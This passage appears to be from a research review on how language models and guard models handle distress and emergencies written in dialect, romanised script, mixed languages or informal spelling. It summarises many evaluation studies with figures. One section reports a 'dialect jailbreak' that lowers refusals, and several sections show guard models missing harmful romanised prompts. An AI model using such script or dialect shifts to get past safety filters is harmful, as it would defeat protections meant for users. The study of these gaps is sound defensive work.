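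Chatbots have trouble with indirect signals even in ordinary English. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent each of 2,046 messages from twelve public collections of mental-health conversations to five models three times. The models saw each message without any earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini rated the replies on a five-point scale that psychologists and other specialists had designed, where 1 meant harmful.

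Most replies were good, but results varied widely between models. On messages about self-harm, 1.2% of GPT-5 nano's replies were harmful, compared with 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's. The models generally responded well when users stated their distress openly. They did worse when the signs of distress were indirect or ambiguous, or when a user only asked for information about a method. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues give examples of this but no separate error rate for indirect messages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

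In one example from the preprint of the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, a user mentions having drafted a "farewell letter" and asks what else to do "before I'm gone". GPT-4o mini responded as if the user were leaving a job, with a checklist that included updating LinkedIn and returning company property. Yet the message was labelled as suicidal ideation, and GPT-4o mini was also the model that labelled the test messages. It could evidently identify the risk when classifying the message but did not address it when answering the request, so a test of classification alone would have missed this failure.

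Human experts also disagree about such messages. Four specialists labelled a separate set of 206 messages, and when one called a message an anxiety crisis, about half the time another said there was no crisis. This makes it hard to say how many indirect signals a system ought to catch. Annotators who do not know a dialect will presumably disagree even more, or agree on the wrong label.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used only English messages and did not compare dialects, so their study does not show whether a model that overlooks hints in standard English does worse with hints in a dialect. It is reasonable to expect worse performance, but this could be wrong for some expressions. "My head dey heavy" has conventional meanings that a model can learn like any other vocabulary, whereas an ambiguous farewell letter stays ambiguous however much text a model is trained on.

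### Teaching a model local expressions

Olufadewa and colleagues tried to teach models this vocabulary. They recorded Nigerians aged 18 to 40 answering questions in Pidgin about sleep, appetite and the other topics of the PHQ-9, and transcribed 432 answers. Psychologists, linguists and native speakers scored the severity of each answer and explained its idioms. The team then trained three models on most of the answers and kept 42 for testing.

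| Model | Accuracy on severity | Correct escalation of self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 71.8% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.7% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 100% |

The last column measures whether a system takes a protective action when someone discloses self-harm in a non-standard variety. GPT-4.1's encouraging result suggests that a system can learn to escalate such disclosures in Pidgin when its developers train it on the language and give it explicit rules for a crisis.

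The evidence is weak, though. The paper does not report how many of the test answers disclosed self-harm, so the 100% may represent only a handful of people. The accuracy figures also do not correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 42, which the paper does not explain. Before training, the team standardised the spelling of the transcripts, which removed a difficulty that a real service would face. The participants were also answering questions about their mental health, and a system that recognises a heavy head as a symptom in that setting may miss it when a user mentions it while asking about something else.

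In the pilot, Olufadewa and colleagues also did not test the models on equivalent answers in standard English or report how the models performed before training. Their results therefore can't show whether Pidgin speakers had less protection to begin with, or whether the training closed a gap.

### Psychiatric screening compared by race

A larger study compared groups of people but did not measure dialect. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models transcripts of interviews with 555 Americans and asked whether each person had anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or any current mental disorder. The interviewers had asked about stressful experiences rather than symptoms, so the models had to infer illness from the stories people told. Separate clinical interviews supplied the correct diagnoses.

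Zhu and colleagues found that models were not consistently less accurate for one racial group. Accuracy for PTSD was nearly the same for White and non-White participants in most models. In detecting whether a participant had any disorder, some models were more accurate for White participants and others for non-White participants. The differences for depression and anxiety, however, were more one-sided.

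| Model | Depression, White | Depression, non-White | Anxiety, White | Anxiety, non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 81% | 74% | 65% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 78% | 73% | 63% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76% | 68% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 86% | 82% | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84% | 81% | 69% | 56% |

All five models were less accurate for non-White participants on depression, and four of the five were less accurate for them on anxiety. These nine results are not independent, because every model read the same interviews. Only about 120 participants were not White, so chance could produce a gap of three or four points. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gaps of 13 and 15 points on anxiety. Zhu and colleagues treated the comparison between racial groups as descriptive and did not test whether the differences were significant.

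Showing unequal protection would require figures for recall by race; even a reliable gap in accuracy would not be enough. Only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so a model that always answered "no" would have been almost as accurate as GPT-4.1 Mini. Rates of depression may also have differed between White and non-White participants, which would make a model's accuracy differ between them even if it missed the same share of people with depression in each group. Race is a poor guide to dialect, and a missed diagnosis is less urgent than a missed emergency.

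The study may still help explain why models miss distress that a speaker has described. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote a short explanation of each decision, and Zhu and colleagues counted the words referring to symptoms, difficulties in daily life, and coping or support. When the model missed a person's anxiety, its explanation averaged 1.28 references to coping and support, compared with 0.74 when it identified the anxiety. It also mentioned more symptoms in the cases it missed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models detect symptoms but give them less weight when a person seems to be managing.

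If that is right, it could disadvantage people from communities where people customarily mention family, faith or endurance when describing hardship. A woman who writes that she can't go on, but that her sisters are keeping her fed, might appear to be well supported. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Their counts may also have a simpler explanation, because they came from matching keywords. If a model wrote that a person had *no* flashbacks or nightmares, that may have counted as mentioning two symptoms. A model that listed the symptoms it failed to find would then appear to have found and discounted them.

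### Fewer refusals are not less protection

Haq and Saldías report what they call a "dialect jailbreak". They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some conditions, the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man and a sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Another condition used a plain instruction in standard English.

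Qwen refused nothing, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone. In Haq and Saldías's statistical model, the chance of a refusal fell to nearly zero when dialect replaced a stated identity. They conclude that safety training makes models respond to explicit keywords but not to dialect, so dialect speakers get less filtered answers.

The raw counts suggest a different interpretation. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 of these when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 when it was in plain standard English. The large drop came from leaving out the statement of identity, since African American English still drew slightly more soft refusals than standard English. Only Singlish, with 16, had clearly fewer than the plain instruction.

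The failures to complete the sentence also had little to do with safety. Only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals on policy grounds. A model that asks for the rest of an unfinished sentence has probably misunderstood the task rather than declined it as unsafe. The sentences were harmless, so completing one, such as a sentence about anarchism in Algeria, is not a failure to protect anyone.

Haq and Saldías found that replies to dialect instructions were somewhat more negative in tone. When asked about a former American congressman, the models tended to mention vague "legal trouble" to users who had said they were Black or Singaporean, but told those who wrote in dialect that he had served time in prison. The answer given to dialect writers is blunter but also more informative, so it is hard to see as a loss of protection.

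The experiment also did not test how models understand a message in dialect. The researchers wrote the instruction in dialect with the help of a language model, but left the sentence to complete in standard English. A user in danger would describe the danger itself in dialect. A low refusal rate does not show whether a model would offer a crisis line to someone who needed one.

### The comparison these studies leave out

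A direct test would send a system the same reports of suicidal thoughts or other emergencies in a dialect and in the standard variety, and count how many it missed in each. None of these studies did this. Zhou and colleagues asked matched questions in two varieties, but took them from exams. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used messages about crises but did not compare varieties, and Olufadewa and colleagues measured escalation only in Pidgin. There are good reasons to suspect that systems miss more danger in dialect, but these studies do not show how much more, or whether the strongest current models do so at all.

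## Mixed-language and romanised messages

Unlike dialect, which can change the words a person uses, romanisation changes only the letters, so researchers can send a model the same sentence in two scripts and compare the results. Research on romanised text also includes one of the studies that have come closest so far to testing protection directly, which used real messages from pregnant women, mothers and caregivers in India.

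### Why a change of letters matters

The Hindi word for "not" has one standard spelling in Devanagari, the script normally used for Hindi. In Latin letters, people write it as "nahi", "nahin", "nai", "nhi" or "ni", and nobody considers any of these a mistake. Some romanised words also look like English ones. "Main" means "I" and "me" means "in", so a model that processes the text as English can misread the most common words in a sentence.

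Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, but a rare spelling breaks into fragments that also occur in many unrelated words, so the model has to infer the meaning from the combination. Dropping vowels to type faster makes this even harder.

Knowing a language in its usual script may help a model less than expected with romanised text. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that a text's script shapes how models represent it more than its linguistic structure does. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) show the effect in practice with a small classifier trained to sort Bangla prompts into four levels of risk and scored from 0 to 100. After training on Bangla script alone, it scored 87.2 on new prompts in that script but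 39.4 on the same prompts in Latin letters. After training on romanised prompts alone, it scored 80.2 on romanised text and 44.7 on Bangla script. A version trained on both scripts and on mixed-language text did well on all of them, so a classifier can learn romanised Bangla when the training data includes it.

Developers can easily overlook the problem, because most test sets use native script. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) lists nine earlier collections of mixed-language or Indian-language material, six of which contain no romanised text. Government testing has a similar gap. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and other public bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages. Their report mentions mixed-language input only as a translation flaw, such as an English name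 left in a translated prompt. The exercise covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model, but not users in danger.

### Real messages to a maternal health service

For *Script Gap* (2025), Khullar, Desai and colleagues worked with a nonprofit in India whose programmes have reached more than 41 million patients and caregivers. Its users send questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp. The researchers drew 3,153 single messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali from about 133,000 conversations.

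The paper reports that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters, though its table gives 702 of 860 for Hindi, which is closer to 82%. In Marathi, Nepali and Kannada, the share was between 39% and 45%. A safety test in Devanagari alone would therefore leave out the script used in most of these Hindi messages.

Human annotators gave each message one of three labels. "Emergency" meant the message described, or could plausibly describe, a symptom needing urgent care. "Non-emergency" covered routine matters such as diet or a baby's sleep, and "insufficient information" was for messages too vague to judge, such as "I am a BP patient". When annotators labelled 200 messages independently, they agreed on 87.5% of them.

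Eight models then did the same task with written rules and a list of emergency symptoms. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Sarvam-M, which is specialised for Indian languages. The rules required them to choose "emergency" when unsure between that label and "insufficient information". Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so the exact error rates are dated.

The main measure was weighted F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of messages with that label that a model finds with how often the model is right when it uses the label. Weighted F1 averages the scores for the three labels, giving more weight to the more common ones. The five best models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages than on those in native script. The largest gap for any one model and language was 24 points. Sarvam-M scored nearly 7 points lower on romanised messages despite its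 specialisation.

These were different messages from different people, so the gap could have come from their content rather than their script. Khullar and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they took 453 mostly English prompts from HealthBench, a medical test set in which physicians had judged how urgent each case was. GPT-4o translated every prompt into both scripts of all six languages, which kept the medical content the same. Five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions.

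For the second check, GPT-4o converted the real romanised messages into native script. This raised the score of Qwen3-80B, an open model, from 70.5 to 78.0, almost the same as its 78.2 on messages that users had typed in native script. GPT-4o's own score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above its native-script score. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the messages were written.

### Where the missed emergencies go

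To tell whether a model misses more emergencies, one has to look at which labels it gave to which messages, because a lower F1 score does not show this. The table gives the average for four of the best models.

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
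| Emergency | Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Romanisation mainly affected messages that reported no emergency. On average, the models labelled 83.4% of these correctly in native script but only 67.4% in romanised text. Average emergency recall fell by just 1.4 points, from 66.8% to 65.4%, so the models recognised danger almost equally well in both scripts. They still missed about a third of all emergencies, whichever form the messages took.

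When the models missed an emergency, they also more often called it a non-emergency in native script and "insufficient information" in romanised text. Which mistake is worse depends on what a service does with messages labelled "insufficient information". If it asks the user a question or alerts a nurse, 84.8% of romanised emergencies get some attention, compared with 78.7% of those in native script. If it does nothing, only correctly labelled emergencies get help, and people who write in native script have the slight 1.4-point advantage.

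The user will probably answer even a good follow-up question in the same spelling that the model failed to read the first time. A nurse following up would also have to read many harmless messages to find the urgent ones, because a quarter of romanised non-emergencies get the same label. Khullar and colleagues propose having the model process these messages a second time, but they did not study what happened to users after their messages were labelled.

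The average also hides large differences between languages. The next table shows emergency recall for the two models with per-language results.

| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75.4% | 70.1% | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| Kannada | 50.0% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 62.7% |
| Marathi | 38.6% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 54.8% |
| Nepali | 74.5% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 70.7% |
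| Punjabi | 80.0% | 67.2% | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| Telugu | 64.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| All six | 60.6% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 63.9% |

Overall, GPT-4o recognised a larger share of emergencies in romanised messages than in native-script ones, but in four of the six languages it recognised a smaller share. This is possible because the two groups contain different mixes of languages, which also partly explains why the overall averages are nearly equal. Hindi, in which GPT-4o did fairly well, makes up 40% of the romanised messages but only 15% of the native-script ones. Marathi, in which it did badly, makes up 9% of the romanised messages and 24% of the native-script ones. For Punjabi, both models' recall was about 13 or 14 points lower in romanised text.

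These figures also have limitations. Only 87 Nepali messages were romanised, for example, and not all of them were emergencies, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The surprising Marathi result may partly reflect unreliable labels, since the annotators agreed on only 13 of the 17 native-script Marathi messages they checked. Above all, the messages in the two scripts did not describe the same emergencies. The HealthBench prompts would allow a cleaner comparison, but the average gap of 5.4 points is again in F1 rather than recall.

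### The estimate of two million errors

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million excess errors at their partner organisation alone. They multiply the 41 million people it has reached by the share of romanised messages in the sample and by the average loss of performance on such messages:

41 million × 56% × 8.6% ≈ 2.0 million.

The 8.6% covers all three labels, not just missed emergencies, and most of the loss comes from harmless messages that the models labelled wrongly. If half of all messages were emergencies, romanisation would add 0.7 missed emergencies per hundred messages (half of 1.4) and 8.0 mislabelled non-emergencies (half of 16.0), so missed emergencies would be about 8% of the extra errors. If fewer messages were emergencies, missed emergencies would make up an even smaller share.

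The estimate also assumes that every person the organisation has reached sends one message to an automated triage system. The study analysed past messages and did not deploy such a system. The 56% comes from a sample that the researchers chose to cover every language, so the organisation's actual traffic may contain a different mix.

### Misunderstanding and misjudgement

A model can mislabel a message because it misunderstood the words, or because it understood them but misjudged the urgency. To distinguish these causes, Khullar and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning before choosing a label. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reasoning captured what the user meant, regardless of whether the label was right. Its judgements matched those of human annotators about 86% of the time.

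The researchers' instructions to the judge include an example of a failure to understand. A woman who is seven months pregnant writes in romanised Punjabi that she cannot feel her baby moving, and the model thinks she means a seven-month-old baby who does not move. In a case of misjudgement, by contrast, a user asked in romanised Hindi what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o labelled the message "insufficient information", but then described it as a general inquiry in its explanation.

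Misunderstanding accounted for 358 of the 657 errors on real romanised messages, or 54%. The share was 27% in Hindi, 53% in Punjabi, 61% in Marathi, 66% in Nepali, 74% in Telugu and 81% in Kannada. Khullar and colleagues say the model mostly understood the Hindi and Punjabi messages it misclassified. This holds for both languages in the HealthBench translations, but only for Hindi in the real messages.

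The researchers then looked only at 1,527 pairs of HealthBench prompts that the model had understood in both scripts, which left out the hardest ones. Weighted F1 was 74.8% in native script and 70.9% in romanised text. The gap was 11.2 points for Kannada, 8.9 for Marathi and zero for Punjabi. The researchers conclude that romanisation makes the model's decisions worse even when it understands the message.

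Some of the apparent misjudgement may be partial misunderstanding, because the judge accepted reasoning that left out secondary details as long as the main complaint was right. A model might correctly report that a patient has a fever but miss how long it has lasted, which could change the urgency.

Telugu and Kannada users seem to need a model that processes their romanised writing more accurately, but for Hindi users that improvement would leave most of the errors in place.

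### Guard models and romanised text

Many services also pass messages through a guard model, which may be much smaller than the chatbot it protects. In their October 2026 hate-speech tests, Sabadin and colleagues evaluated a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The table shows how often each system missed implicit hate, meaning hateful sentences with no slurs or swear words.

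| System | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

The word list caught nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and the test sentences are in Latin letters. The guard models are far more sophisticated but still did much worse in Hindi than in English, by more than chance would explain. The toxicity classifier, by contrast, missed fewer hateful sentences in Hindi than in English. But it also flagged 58% of the harmless Hindi sentences, so part of its success came from flagging most sentences.

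Larger guard models detected hateful sentences better, but the improvement was much greater in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system gives a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average across nine languages rose from 0.65 for the smallest guard model to 0.81 for both of the larger ones. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the sentences were not especially obscure. PolyGuard's developers had included both languages in its training.

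The larger models are clearly better on average but almost no better for users who write romanised Hindi, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

The 77% miss rate is for hate speech and may not hold for romanised calls for help. Developers also built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, which is a different task from the one tested. The study had no Hindi in Devanagari for comparison. The guard models also did badly on Arabic sentences in Arabic script, so the language itself may explain part of the Hindi result.

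Kabir and colleagues made the missing comparison for Bangla. They took 1,351 offensive or harmful prompts in Bangla script, romanised each one, and made a third version with some Bangla words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. PolyGuard classified 32.7% of the Bangla-script prompts as safe, compared with 60.4% of the romanised ones. For IndicGuard, a guard model for Indian languages, the rate rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. Because the prompts were otherwise the same, this is better evidence that the script causes the misses.

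Six general language models classified the same prompts and passed an average of 47.0% in Bangla script and 63.4% in romanised text. The increase varied widely by model, with Cohere's Command A+ going from 49.2% to 87.8% and Google's Gemma 4 31B only from 47.4% to 49.1%. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better with romanised text but missed more than half of the prompts in each script.

Mixing languages mattered much less, with an average of 49.1%. All six models flagged a request in Bangla script for help disposing of a corpse, but five of them labelled the mixed-language version safe. Given the average, this case is unrepresentative.

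A translation model produced the romanised prompts, and nobody checked them by hand. Its spelling is probably more regular than a frightened person's would be when typing on a phone, so the gap could be larger in practice. Most of the prompts came from safety tests of harmful requests. Some concerned suicide or self-harm, but the results do not show how often a model would miss a plea for help.

Native script does not guarantee good protection either. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) had five models classify posts in Urdu script, translate them into English and classify the translations. The models labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of the posts as hateful or offensive in English but normal in Urdu. If a system misses many harmful posts in native script, it protects users poorly even when the gap between scripts is small.

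### Switching between languages

Mixing languages can lower or raise a model's accuracy. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on altered questions from three standard tests of comprehension and knowledge. When English nouns were replaced with Arabic, French, German or Chinese ones, every model became less accurate. Llama 70B, for example, fell from 70% to 66% or 67%. Putting English words into text in other languages often raised accuracy. Mistral 7B answered 35% of the questions correctly in Arabic and 48% when the Arabic text contained English nouns.

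If this holds for emergencies, whether a model recognises the danger depends largely on which word a person switches. "Meri sister ko bahut bleeding ho rahi hai" means that the writer's sister is bleeding heavily, and a model that understood only the English words might still recognise the emergency. Someone else might write in English that her baby has had "dast" since morning. "Dast" is Hindi for diarrhoea, and a model that didn't understand it would miss the only symptom in the message. Mohamed and colleagues did not test messages of this kind, and the models they tested are now old.

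Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, found that models' performance dropped by about 11% on average when another language was mixed into difficult factual questions. GPT-4.1's score, the best of the eleven models tested, fell from 40.1 to 36.8. They also compared native script with Latin letters for Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu mixed with English, and found no clear advantage for either.

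This result seems to contradict those for health messages and for Bangla, but the tests were very different. The questions in this study contained English words that stayed readable in both versions, and a language model had produced the romanised spelling. The questions were also so difficult that the best model got most of them wrong even in English, and a more readable question doesn't help a model that lacks the knowledge to answer it. The study is a good reason not to assume that romanisation always causes harm, but it is weak evidence that romanisation is harmless in a medical emergency.

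Newer models also do worse on mixed-language, romanised messages. Das and colleagues mixed English with romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil in seven kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 68.7% in plain English to 61.2% with the heaviest mixing, while a small Mistral model's fell by 17.5 percentage points. Recognising toxic text was among the tasks with the lowest accuracy. Because the comparison was with plain English, these drops combine the effects of the language, the mixing and the script.

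### When a failure to understand looks like safety

Safety tests often count a reply as safe if it does not help with a harmful request, so a model can pass because it has not understood the request. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) calls this "incidental non-assistance". The study tested models in ten African languages and English, using prompts about local situations that native speakers had checked. Many replies in the African languages avoided giving harmful help only because they were incoherent, incomplete or off-topic.

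Kabir and colleagues found the same thing in romanised Bangla. Command A+ complied with 32.0% of harmful requests in Bangla script but only 17.8% when they were romanised. It apparently failed to understand the romanised requests rather than becoming more careful, since its rate of appropriate replies to prompts that were merely offensive and deserved a useful answer also fell, from 71.0% to 25.2%.

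The strongest models in *AFRIGUARD* had much smaller gaps between English and the African languages. On a scale from 0 to 100 for handling safety and risk, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, whereas the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured Luna. Specialised guard models did worse than general models at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Some erred mostly by missing unsafe prompts and others by flagging safe ones, so adding a guard model to a service could make either error more common.

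The *AFRIGUARD* prompts included no romanised or mixed-language writing, and they were harmful requests rather than messages from people in distress. The scores therefore understate how bad incidental non-assistance is for someone in distress. A confused reply to a request for a weapon does little damage, but a woman who cannot feel her baby moving is left without help if she gets the same reply.

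## Misspelled, informal and low-literacy messages

The effects of poor writing are harder to isolate than those of script, which a researcher can change without changing the words. One message may combine typing mistakes, an informal tone, a small vocabulary and a gap in medical knowledge. Studies often group these together, although each could mislead a system differently.

### Four differences in one message

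A woman whose calf swelled after a long flight and who is now short of breath may have a blood clot in her lungs, so she needs emergency care.

If she types badly, she might write "my calf is swolen and i cant breth". This contains all the facts, but a model could misread a misspelled word. An informal version, "my leg is massive lol and I'm puffing like my nan", also contains the facts, but a model could take the joke as a sign that the problem is mild. If she knows little English, she might write "leg big one side, air not enough". Nothing is misspelled, but the model has to recognise "air not enough" as breathlessness.

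Limited health knowledge may not show in a person's writing. A user might ask in faultless English which cream helps a swollen calf, and not mention that she is short of breath because she blames it on being unfit. Her breathlessness makes the case urgent, but correcting spelling won't reveal it, so the system has to ask about other symptoms.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) separated some of these features for ordinary writing tasks. The researchers had a model translate real Chinese requests into English of varying quality, with separate settings for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their replies, and the paper concludes that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities.

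Its results on the overall quality of replies don't quite fit that conclusion. Content and mechanics had larger effects than vocabulary and grammar. When a message scored one point higher on a feature, on a four-point scale, the reply scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Using a model ten times larger raised the score by about 0.21 points. This suggests that poor spelling and thin content each make replies modestly worse, but the tasks were ones such as drafting and editing, so the results don't show how often a model would miss an emergency.

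### Nine alterations to patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether surface features change medical advice. They took a little over 200 patient questions, some from Reddit and some attached to cancer records that GPT-4 had invented, and altered each in nine ways. Two alterations swapped or removed the patient's gender. A language model made two more, rewriting the message to sound uncertain ("I think", "maybe") or colourful ("Oh god", "really"). Simple software made the other five, which replaced full stops with exclamation marks, put the text in all capitals, put it in all lower case, added stray spaces and line breaks, or added typos.

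GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version three times. All four are now superseded. The smaller Llama model then read the replies and noted whether each one told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other medical resource. The researchers calculated three measures:

- The treatment shift rate is the share of cases in which the altered message received different advice.
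- The reduced care rate is the share in which the advice moved towards less care, for example from seeing a doctor to managing at home.
- The reduced care error rate counts those moves only where a clinician had judged that the patient needed the care. Such judgements existed for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit ones.

A model can also give different answers to the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues ran the unaltered messages repeatedly and measured how much the advice varied. The figures below, for advice on managing at home, are percentage points above that variation.

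| Alteration | Changed advice | Reduced care | Wrongly reduced care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

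The paper's headline figure is that the alterations changed this advice by about 7 to 9% on average. This is a fair average, but only three of the nine results fall within that range. The figure also counts changes in both directions, so it is not the share of patients whom a model wrongly told to stay at home.

Typos changed the advice in 7.0% more cases than rerunning the same message did, but changes towards less care rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 2.6. Most of the extra changes must therefore have been towards more care. However, wrongly reduced care rose by a statistically significant 1.8 points, and the models moved away from recommending a visit to a clinician in 1.9% more cases.

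Stray spaces, by contrast, hardly made the advice less consistent, but more of the changes went against the patient. They changed the advice on whether to see a clinician only 0.9 percentage points more often than a rerun did, yet changes away from a visit rose by 4.0 points. If both figures are right, changes towards a visit must have become rarer.

Typing without capitals, as many people do on their phones, reduced care by 5.2 points, more than any other alteration except colourful language. The paper reports that overall accuracy did not change, even though the models wrongly reduced care more often.

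The typos were not very realistic. Software inserted or substituted random letters at 3% of positions, producing phrases such as "pastV feWw days". People are more likely to drop a letter, hit a neighbouring key or spell a word as it sounds. Gourabathina and colleagues present typos and stray spaces as simulating patients with limited English or little technical skill, but neither changes a patient's vocabulary or which symptoms she mentions.

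One supplementary check is hard to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. The team repeated the experiment with random variation turned off, so that an unchanged message should always get the same answer. According to the text, the alterations changed the advice in 24% of cases, against an assumed baseline of zero. But the table lists 24% as the baseline and 24.8% as the figure for typos. If the table is right, typos added less than one percentage point, far less than the text implies. The check therefore cannot confirm the main results, though they do not depend on it.

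In a further test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Typos lowered their accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on whether the case was presented as a summary or a conversation. Exclamation marks lowered it by 5.2 to 7.6 points, so these models seem sensitive to almost any change. The researchers likewise say they want to show that answers change, not that a particular alteration will reliably make them better or worse.

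### Tone, and what physicians make of it

A patient's tone might be a legitimate reason to change the advice, since doctors may also respond to doubt or alarm. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) therefore compares GPT-4o and four open models, all now old, with ten physicians. The benchmark covers colourful language, uncertain language and changes of gender, but not spelling.

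On unaltered cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on unaltered cases, but no alteration lowered it by more than 3.6 points.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewriting. The models' accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points on average, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. Selecting cases this way guarantees some of the physicians' stability because it removes the cases on which they changed their minds, but it also makes it less likely that the models were responding to a real change in the patient's condition.

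Colourful language moved advice towards less care in the 2025 experiment. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, by contrast, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the alterations often increased this tendency. Qwen2.5-32B was an exception on home care, since under some alterations it more often failed to recommend care that patients needed. A dramatic message may therefore lead to an unnecessary appointment or too little help, depending on the model.

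### A statement about the patient

Researchers can also study literacy by stating a person's literacy level in the prompt. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) added one line to each of 352 records of children in an emergency department, such as a note that the family needed an interpreter. The symptoms, vital signs and examination results stayed the same. Ten open models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale and were told to ignore language, health literacy and similar background.

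The October 2026 audit gives separate results on language and literacy for two versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one of which the researchers had trained on triage cases. The table shows how often each added line made a version rate the child as less urgent (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage) than it had without the line.

| Added line | Original, less urgent | Original, more urgent | Trained, less urgent | Trained, more urgent |
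|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Clear understanding | 18.5% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Limited understanding | 4.6% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

When told that a family needed an interpreter, the original model raised the urgency for 60 children and lowered it for 31. "Limited understanding" also raised urgency more often than it lowered it, while "clear understanding" mostly lowered it. On this evidence, the original model was more cautious with families who had trouble communicating. Training removed most of that caution, and the trained version lowered urgency more often than it raised it when a family needed an interpreter. The trained version still responded to added lines, since a note that the child was having a seizure raised urgency in every case.

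The study compares the model's new ratings with its earlier ones rather than with the correct ones, so some of the changes may have been corrections. The model is also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

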